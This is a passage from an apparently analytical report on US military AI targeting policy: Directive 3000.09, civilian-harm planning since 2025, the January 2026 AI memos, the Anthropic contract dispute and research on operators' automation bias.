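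It is hard to establish how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that officials had granted waivers, and that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The Pentagon has mostly declined to discuss how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without a public record of decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether this demanding procedure deters bad proposals or has almost no effect.

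### Why the directive leaves out decision aids

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This rightly excludes most office software, but on the usual reading, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways share, it also excludes software that proposes targets.

The result is odd because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers much of what Maven does. It includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritize selected targets. If a gun turret contains software that does these jobs for its gunner, the software must go through rigorous testing, its display must be clear to a trained operator, and the department must certify the gunner's training. The directive requires none of this if the same software runs on a headquarters screen and sends the chosen target to an artillery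 battery ten miles away. Neither system would need senior review, because a person selects the target in both.

Some people who use Maven don't recognise the distinction. Kraus reports that General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was passing targets to Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. A lawyer might also argue that Maven and the battery form one weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in its definition. That reading has not prevailed so far.

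The case for closing the gap is that software at headquarters can do as much harm as software inside a gun. If an analyst follows the software's suggestion and wrongly confirms a clinic as a command post, the shell does the same damage in either case. The headquarters software may well be more dangerous, because one bad database entry can reach every unit that shares the screen. The commander's approval is also a weaker safeguard when the software has already narrowed her choices.

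Leaving decision aids out of the directive is defensible. Commanders have always used maps, databases and staff summaries that contain mistakes, and review by three under secretaries would be excessive for something as simple as a spreadsheet. The law of war still applies to every strike. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles also apply, and they call for testing throughout a system's life, though they are much less specific than the directive. A narrower rule could answer most of this objection by extending the testing and training requirements, but not the senior review, to software that nominates or ranks targets. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a broader extension, to target selection and mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst called that proposal a "big change".

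### Civilian-harm planning and its decline since 2025

Civilian-harm planning applies to operations rather than equipment, so it can catch mistakes that began with a decision aid. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives. It called for intelligence staff to learn more about the civilians around potential targets, and for independent "red teams" to challenge plans and help prevent mistaken identifications. One objective dealt with misidentified targets and cognitive bias, of which automation bias is a form. Joint Special Operations Command developed its own bias training and included it in mission rehearsals.

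The specialists advise a commander but cannot veto a strike. However, Congress has required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties that meets certain criteria, to oversee compliance with it, and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands with analysis and training.

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four (an appendix to the report counts six and five). That month the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish the centre or shrink it sharply. By April 2026 the defense secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The centre had lost leaders and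 many staff, and the Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a shared database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025.

The 2025 proposals are only partly to blame. The inspector general also found that slow hiring had delayed the plan, and that the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. No one knows how many lives the plan saved while it was running. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon did not agree.

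The inspector general asked for a plan to bring the department into compliance with the law. The under secretary for policy replied that it had already complied, because it had appointed the senior official whom Congress required and the centre still had a full-time staff. He added that the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that a review of it would finish by the end of 2026. The inspector general rejected the claim of compliance, because the law also lists what the official must do, including keeping uniform records and sharing lessons. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands also saw a military reason to restore the work, because striking the wrong target wastes munitions.

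The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cited public reporting that about 90 percent of the civilian-harm mission was gone, a percentage the inspector general does not give.

Losing the database most harms the military's ability to learn from its mistakes. The Intercept noted that, on the day the report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A military that cannot check such reports cannot tell how many of its errors began with a bad software recommendation. It will also tend to undercount the harm when deciding whether the next system needs a trial.

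### A smaller test office

In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth also ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from more than 90 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

Directive 3000.09 still required the office to set standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, judge the results and decide what data to collect after fielding. Unless nearly all the posts it lost were redundant, an office half the size has to examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each. This is a bad time to lose testers, because the Pentagon is also trying to field software that changes every few weeks.

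### The January 2026 memo and the Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for contractors. The most important is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since 2025. In it Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

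Hegseth doesn't define "imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behavior matches what its developers or users intend, so the phrase presumably covers software that behaves in ways its users did not want. It may also cover software that is unreliable. In either case, he states a conclusion about risk without estimating either of the risks he compares.

The memo then lists "blockers" that officials must eliminate, including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and network authorisations for software. A Barrier Removal Board is to meet monthly, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" and to pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that month that these obstacles would go to the deputy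 secretary, who can also waive senior review under Directive 3000.09.

A non-statutory requirement comes from the Pentagon's own rules rather than from an act of Congress. On a literal reading, the board's power extends to many of the checks.

| Check | Where the requirement comes from | What the board could waive, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Pentagon directives | The review procedure, though not the law of war that the lawyers apply |
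| Test and evaluation | Statute for major weapons programmes; Pentagon policy for most other systems | Trials that only policy requires, which may include most trials of decision aids |
| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | The whole review |
| Civilian-harm planning | Statute for the policy and the centre; a Pentagon plan for many of the details | Details such as red teams and bias training |

Officials might read the board's waiver power more narrowly. Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure, limited to urgent military need, and Hegseth does not say whether the board can bypass it. The memo gives the board this power but doesn't show that the board has used it on a targeting system. But the memo also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or estimate the harm that a waived test might have prevented.

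The under secretary for research and engineering also has conflicting roles, having to both defend the tests and remove them as obstacles. Under Directive 3000.09, this official oversees developmental testing and must approve autonomous weapons before formal development. But the same official sets up the board and, under the memo, receives monthly reports on how fast the priority projects are moving.

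Emil Michael, who holds the post, wants speed because he believes the Pentagon has used too little AI in the past, a view reported in Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said when the strategy came out, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If he is right about the past, troops have gone without useful tools for years, partly because of paperwork that made nobody safer.

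The illustrative decision model shows when Hegseth's claim about risk would be true. With the invented numbers used earlier, a six-month assessment gives up 6 units of benefit, so fielding first is the better choice if an uncaught flaw would do less than about 43 units of harm. A flaw in an assistant that drafts routine correspondence might do 10. Assessing that assistant for six months would avoid an expected 1.4 units of harm, so Hegseth would be right to hurry. He would be wrong to hurry the targeting aid, because an uncaught flaw in it would do 60 units of harm.

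The memo applies a single ranking of the risks to both kinds of software. Its priority projects include chatbots for three million staff and AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the targeting cycle). Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In peacetime, this would raise the benefit they assign to a tool without making it more useful.

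In the model, a Barrier Removal Board does best by shortening assessments without weakening them. Suppose it cuts the targeting aid's assessment from six months to two by removing duplicate paperwork, and testers still find 70 percent of serious flaws. The sum of lost benefit and expected harm falls from 9.6 to 5.6. If the board waives the assessment altogether, the sum rises to 12. One of the memo's projects aims to speed up simulation. That could give testers a cheap way to plant errors in front of operators, which would help shorten assessments without weakening them. But the memo classes both slow contracting and testing as blockers. It directs officials to measure how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but does not require them to measure how often users approve wrong recommendations.

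### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can set their own limits in the terms on which they sell AI models. Hegseth's memo called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to all contracts for AI services.

Anthropic's model Claude runs inside Maven. CSIS reports that the company's July 2025 contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed. When Anthropic refused to remove them in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results. Arms Control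 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's measures unprecedented and coercive.

Pentagon officials argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions they can carry out. The argument has force, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that her software will keep working during a war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. His claim about weapons is an engineering judgment, which test and evaluation is meant to settle. It is not strange for a company to refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

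"Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard where the law requires little. If no statute requires the Pentagon to test a decision aid with the people who will use it, fielding it without that testing can be lawful. Contract terms are a weak safeguard too, because the Pentagon can switch to another supplier. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

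Neither side's position would have closed the gap in Directive 3000.09, because the disputed terms concerned surveillance and weapons that act without a person. In Maven, Claude helps staff list and rank targets that people then approve, a use that appears to fall outside both restrictions. But replacing Claude could change how Maven behaves. A different language model may rank targets or word uncertainty differently, and analysts who have learned when to distrust Claude will have to learn this again for the new model. The directive would require new tests after such a change to a weapon, but it doesn't require them for a decision aid.

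### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

In May 2026 Emil Michael told senators that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He cited the growing capability of the technology and the threat, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, Small Wars Journal reports.

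The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 rules may already have changed. Work on other approval rules has continued. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons. Haste is easier to defend for these weapons, since troops under drone attack lose a lot by waiting, and the 2023 directive already exempts many supervised defensive systems from senior review.

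An update could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the definitions updated but not rewritten from scratch, because people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger to American troops and allies if a revision speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits commanders’ and operators’ ability to exercise judgment.

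The definitions may soon matter more for Maven. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" to replace systems in which a person initiates them. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

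If software began to choose targets and start attacks while a person only watched, the 2023 directive would classify it, together with the weapons it controlled, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system rather than an advisory tool. Except in the exempt defensive uses, the system would need senior approval before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the review or the new directive dropped it.

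## How operators come to over-rely on automated advice

Before a commander approves a strike, an analyst has usually accepted something the software proposed. Even a conscientious analyst may check very little, because each shortcut does no harm as long as the software is right.

### From a recommendation to an approval

Suppose an analyst on a night shift is watching three video feeds and answering messages when the software labels a water tanker "launcher" and proposes it as a target. She now only has to decide whether she has a reason to disagree, whereas without the label she would have had to work out what the vehicle was.

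The label also makes it easier to turn to other work, so she answers a waiting message. When she returns to the screen, she relies on the label instead of rewinding the video or comparing it with last week's image of the same street. Ten minutes earlier, the camera recorded people filling buckets from the vehicle. She may never watch that footage, or she may watch it and explain it away, perhaps by supposing that the software has radar data she hasn't seen. Either way she confirms the label, and the next person in the chain sees a nomination that a human has checked.

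Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, an operator follows automated advice without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the advice anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as deference to the machine.

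Both forms require that the person could realistically have found and understood evidence of the error. If the only sign that the vehicle was a tanker was in a database the analyst could not open, she made a mistake but did not show automation bias.

### Advice as a shortcut

One explanation is that people save mental effort where they can. Reading an automated label is easier than weighing a vehicle's shape, heat and movements, so operators rely on the label and stop examining the evidence themselves. If that is why they make errors, most of the errors should disappear when somebody shows them the contrary evidence.

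Skitka tested this prediction with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft. They received a computer instruction to shut down the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two other groups, who imagined a faulty car and an overheating nuclear reactor, showed no overall preference for the computer either. Skitka concluded that the students in her flight simulations, who had followed so many wrong instructions, had probably failed to check their instruments rather than read them and discounted the readings.

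That conclusion may not apply to everyone. In the aircraft scenario the students fell into two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges, which the average did not show. The scenarios also removed much of the temptation to take a shortcut, since nobody had to look for the evidence while doing another job.

The car and reactor scenarios revealed a different tendency, a preference for action. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students leaned towards acting, whether the computer or the gauges had proposed it. The preference was strongest when acting seemed safe or when doing nothing might release radioactivity. A target nomination is also a recommendation to act, and when the target is about to move, doing nothing seems to risk losing the chance to strike. An analyst might therefore approve a bad nomination partly because it recommends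 action, and she might do the same if a human colleague had proposed it.

### Excess trust

People may also read the contrary evidence and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. If they trust it more than its performance warrants, they will make errors despite having read the evidence. If this explanation is correct, their errors should depend on what they believe about the system, and they should give the same advice more weight when they think a machine produced it.

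Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that supports the second prediction. Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

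Trust can also be hard to correct. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err then raised their trust in it.

However, excess trust does not explain the results of Skitka's flight simulations very well. Her students underestimated their automated aid: on average they thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Someone who believes an aid is wrong nearly one time in five has good reason to check the gauges, yet these students usually followed it even when it was wrong.

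One objection to calling deference a bias is that an analyst may do well to follow software that is right more often than she is, even when she disagrees with it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether her trust is appropriate depends on how well the system actually performs, not on her confidence in herself. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a credit-scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers. He still follows its advice on an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income because the system has a good general record. An analyst who follows a detector in a snowstorm, knowing that it performs badly in snow, makes the same mistake.

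The reply works when the person knows of a specific weakness. It works less well when the only evidence of bias is a bad outcome, since someone who sensibly follows a better judge will still be wrong sometimes. Testers therefore have to count how often deferring helped as well as how often it hurt. Rosbach and colleagues did this with pathologists, who improved their estimates 29 times by switching to an AI's advice and made them worse 38 times.

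### Divided attention and time pressure

A third account attributes over-reliance to limited attention. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency, meaning monitoring the automation less closely than one should, arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This account predicts that operators will make more errors as their other duties increase, and few when they have only one task.

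Later evidence only partly supports this. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as interpreting heart traces. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with 120 final-year medical students, the researchers expected complex tasks and interruptions to produce more errors, but neither had any effect. An analyst with a single task and no interruptions may therefore still accept an incorrect automated label.

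Too little work may also make operators worse at checking automated advice. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to match the demands on it. If they are right, an analyst who has spent hours confirming correct labels has less attention to give when an odd one appears, and relieving her of other duties might make her checks worse.

Time pressure limits how much evidence people can examine. If a proper check takes three minutes and the pace the Army hopes for leaves each person 72 seconds per decision, a targeting cell can properly check at most 40 percent of its nominations, however alert its members are. Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more common. In Rosbach's study, pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often when rushed, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did follow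 it.

### Advice that is hard to check

Evidence may support both the shortcut and trust accounts because some advice is easier to check than other advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, earlier work by Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when all the contrary data were in plain view. When people had to find the data, their attention and effort mattered more. An analyst who can see the buckets on the screen and approves the strike anyway probably trusts the software too much. If the buckets appear only in older footage, she is more likely to have stopped looking.

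Some advice is much harder to check than a label on a vehicle. To test an estimate of civilian harm, the analyst would need to know how the weapon behaves, what the building's walls are made of and how many people are inside. A ranking of targets is even harder to check, because no photograph can show that one matters more than another. Parasuraman and Manzey found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when it does not show users a confidence level for each case.

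*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that people are especially likely to over-rely on automated advice when a case is ambiguous, a condition is rare, or the screen encourages them to accept the advice by default. Ambiguity makes people need help more and leaves them less able to judge it.

A check can also be less independent than it looks. Suppose the analyst compares the "launcher" label with a database and finds a launcher listed at the same address. If the same detector added that entry last week after mislabeling the same tanker, she has only found the original error again.

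### Shared responsibility and fading skill

After their flights, Skitka's students rated how far the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility. Those who gave higher ratings more often followed wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match) and more often missed events that the aid did not announce (0.44). This does not show that off-loading responsibility caused the errors, because students who had followed the aid throughout may simply have been describing what they did.

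Adding a second person did not reduce errors when Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. She had considered that working with someone might sharpen people's attention, but also that people often make less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen. Skitka's co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so her result is weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check.

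People in a targeting chain have many opportunities to rely on one another. The analyst expects the commander to look closely, and the commander assumes the analyst already has. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the wrong nominations, one in eight gets through. If the second and third reviewers only confirm that the first has signed, half get through, although the record still shows three approvals.

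Even a careful reviewer can lose the ability to recognise errors. An analyst who has spent a year confirming the boxes a system draws around suspected launchers has had little practice at finding launchers herself, and a newcomer may never learn how. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people in this position may be unprepared when they have to take over from the system, and may not know which tasks it was handling.

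Aviation shows how over-reliance on automation can develop. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, observe that automation has made flying much safer but gives pilots fewer chances to handle difficult situations. They discuss Air France Flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crash raised concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, though the crew had also faced a barrage of confusing alerts.

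Over-reliance becomes harder to reverse as operators lose skill. An analyst gets less practice the more she relies on the software, and once she can no longer tell a launcher from a tanker, she is right to trust it more than herself.

### Why a more accurate system can leave more errors

A simple formula shows how the software's accuracy and the analyst's vigilance combine. Suppose a share e of the software's nominations is wrong. The analyst catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share o of the valid ones. The share of cases that end in error is

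final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first part counts wrong nominations she approves, and the second counts valid ones she rejects. The table applies the formula to 1,000 nominations, with invented rates and rounded results.

| Situation | e | c | o | Wrong ones approved | Valid ones rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 10% | 80% | 2% | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 80 | 5 | 85 |
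| Better software, greater over-reliance | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Strong aversion | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The calculation assumes that every nomination is either valid or wrong, that the analyst reviews all of them and that her rates stay the same from case to case. It treats the two kinds of error as equally bad and ignores targets the software never nominated. It also assumes that the averse analyst catches no more wrong nominations than the careful one, though she would probably catch a few more because she is more suspicious.

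In the third row the software makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but the final number of errors rises from 38 to 50 because the analyst catches only five wrong nominations instead of 80. If she caught more than about a third of the better software's errors, the final number would be lower than in the first row, so the result depends on a steep fall in her vigilance.

The totals also show how much the analyst contributes. If she approved everything without looking, the original software would produce 100 errors and the better software 50. In the third row, then, her review achieves almost nothing, and the averse analyst in the fourth row does worse than no review at all. Review reduces the total only when

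e·c > (1 − e)·o

The more accurate the software is, the more discriminating a reviewer has to be to be useful. If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong nomination as a valid one. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

But the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Approving a strike on a water tanker may kill the people around it, while rejecting a real launcher may lose a chance to destroy it or leave it free to fire. If one wrong approval is as harmful as ten wrong rejections, the over-reliant analyst with the original software becomes the worst of the four and the averse analyst moves from last place to second, which a single accuracy score for a targeting cell would not show.

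There is evidence that people become less vigilant when software is reliably accurate. Kahn and colleagues' study of cadets quotes Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. How steady the performance is may matter as much as how good it is, because an occasional bad spell reminds people to check.

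Part of the decline in checking is reasonable. An analyst who reviews 100 nominations a day will see about ten wrong ones if the software errs 10 percent of the time, but only about one if it errs 1 percent of the time. At the lower rate, she must check ten times as many nominations for each error she finds, and she gets less practice at recognising errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Clinicians are reportedly most likely to accept the machine's guidance when it advises that a case is normal. The equivalent in targeting is software that shows no warning about a clinic next to the target.

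The errors that remain as a system improves may also be harder to spot. Developers can fix the obvious failures first, leaving errors on camouflaged or unusual objects that confuse people too. A usually reliable system can still make confident predictions about things unlike its training data, and its users may already have learned to trust it under easier conditions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system brought a baseline of trust to other systems that might be less capable. Similarly, an analyst who learned to rely on a detector over open desert could trust it just as much over a crowded town.

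### What fluent text from language models changes

When software draws a yellow box around a vehicle in an image, an analyst can compare the box with what is inside it. A language model might instead give her a paragraph explaining that the vehicle arrived after dark, is the right length for a launcher and has parked beside a suspected depot. The paragraph would read just as smoothly if the arrival time were made up.

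Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI errors are often plausible but false, so users get no obvious sign of failure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that doctors will easily overlook such errors because accepting the output takes the least effort. A written explanation may make an analyst even more likely to accept the output unchecked, since it looks like the result of the search the analyst would otherwise have done. Reading it also leaves the analyst less time to examine the images it is based on.

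Automated advice can make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less taxing with the AI, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also found automation bias among physicians using a language model that was sometimes wrong. Neither study involved targeting, but both suggest that an analyst's feeling that she understands a case is a poor measure of how well she checked it.

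Text can make checking easier if every claim links to the image or report behind it, but the analyst still has to open the links. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because its second answer may rest on the same mistaken premise as the first.

### When standing orders produce the same errors

An analyst may approve a wrongly nominated target because her orders tell her to. Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance on decision aids mainly to human error, except where operating procedures instruct people to carry out algorithmic recommendations without critical thought. Under such a procedure, an analyst might recognise that a nominated launcher is actually a tanker and still have to pass it on as a launcher.

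The US Army and Navy set different rules for Patriot and Aegis, two similar air-defence systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and that critics faulted the Army's training for favouring "rote drills" over judgment. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track on Aegis, even when the system could do it automatically. Their brief describes the Army's choices as institutionalising automation bias. That is reasonable if years of drills taught operators to trust the machine, since they would probably keep trusting it after the guidance was withdrawn. But an operator who doubts the machine and follows the guidance anyway isn't biased in the psychological sense.

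Incentives can have much the same effect as orders. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. An analyst who must justify every rejection in writing, but not every approval, is under similar pressure.

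Whether errors come from automation bias or from misuse of the system affects who is responsible for them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Israeli analysts using Lavender had no reasonable time to verify its targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that analysts had only seconds to verify targets were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The two articles differ on the facts, but under both explanations much of the responsibility lies with the people who set the rules.

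Obedience and inattention both lower c, so the error formula alone cannot be used to tell them apart. An evaluator could separate them by giving analysts the same planted errors under two sets of instructions, one requiring them to accept the software's output and the other letting them reject it. The analysts would also privately record what they thought each object was. If they identify the tanker in both trials but pass it on as a launcher only when required to accept the software's output, vigilance training will not help until somebody changes that requirement.

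## Evidence from aviation, medicine, driving and public administration

Since the early 1990s, civilian researchers have planted errors in automated advice to see how pilots, doctors, civil servants and students respond. The results are more mixed than the term "automation bias" suggests. In some experiments, professionals followed most of the wrong advice they received. In large trials, though, doctors with automated help found more disease than doctors without it. Researchers in the Netherlands also found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

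### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The best-known experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), put 80 students in a flight simulation. Those with an automated aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions but still did better overall than those without one.

The table shows why by splitting the session's 100 events according to whether the aid worked. Skitka's report to NASA gives the totals and the results for the 88 routine events, and the results for the other 12 are the difference between the two.

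| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped raising their score once it failed on about 20 percent of events instead of 12 percent. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times the harm of an error on a routine event, the students would have been better off without the aid, even though it raised their score.

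The aid also did not free the students to concentrate on other work. They were no better than the others at their main task, keeping a symbol on a moving target, and they found the session just as difficult.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested 25 professional pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some remembered signs of fire that had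 never appeared.

The trial was small, the pilots knew they were in a simulator, and there was no comparison group without the alerting system. In another simulator study that did have a comparison group, 75 percent of crews whose checklist automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with a paper checklist.

The pilots did not act as they thought they should, which matters for anyone who assesses a targeting cell by interviewing its members. An analyst may sincerely believe she never confirms a launcher based on the label alone, even if she does.

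In a 1993 paper on "automation-induced complacency", Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether variation in an automated system's reliability affects how closely people watch it. They had 24 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system caught a constant share of faults for some participants and a varying share for others. Participants noticed about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 percent when it varied. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all the failures.

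The result suggests that analysts could find it harder to supervise a detector with the same error rate in all weathers than one whose performance visibly drops in snow. The participants were not pilots, and they had only a few sessions to learn the system.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias affected medicine long before the current generation of AI. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. Most found that people performed better with decision-support software, though researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Where the reviewers could pool results, wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26 percent. Most of the software predated modern machine learning, so this figure does not reliably predict how doctors respond to current tools.

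Doctors also follow wrong advice outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

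The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The last two columns below apply these rates to a test with 30 percent wrong suggestions, as in the experiment, and to one with 2 percent.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, 30% of suggestions wrong | Overall, 2% wrong |
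|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% | 82% |

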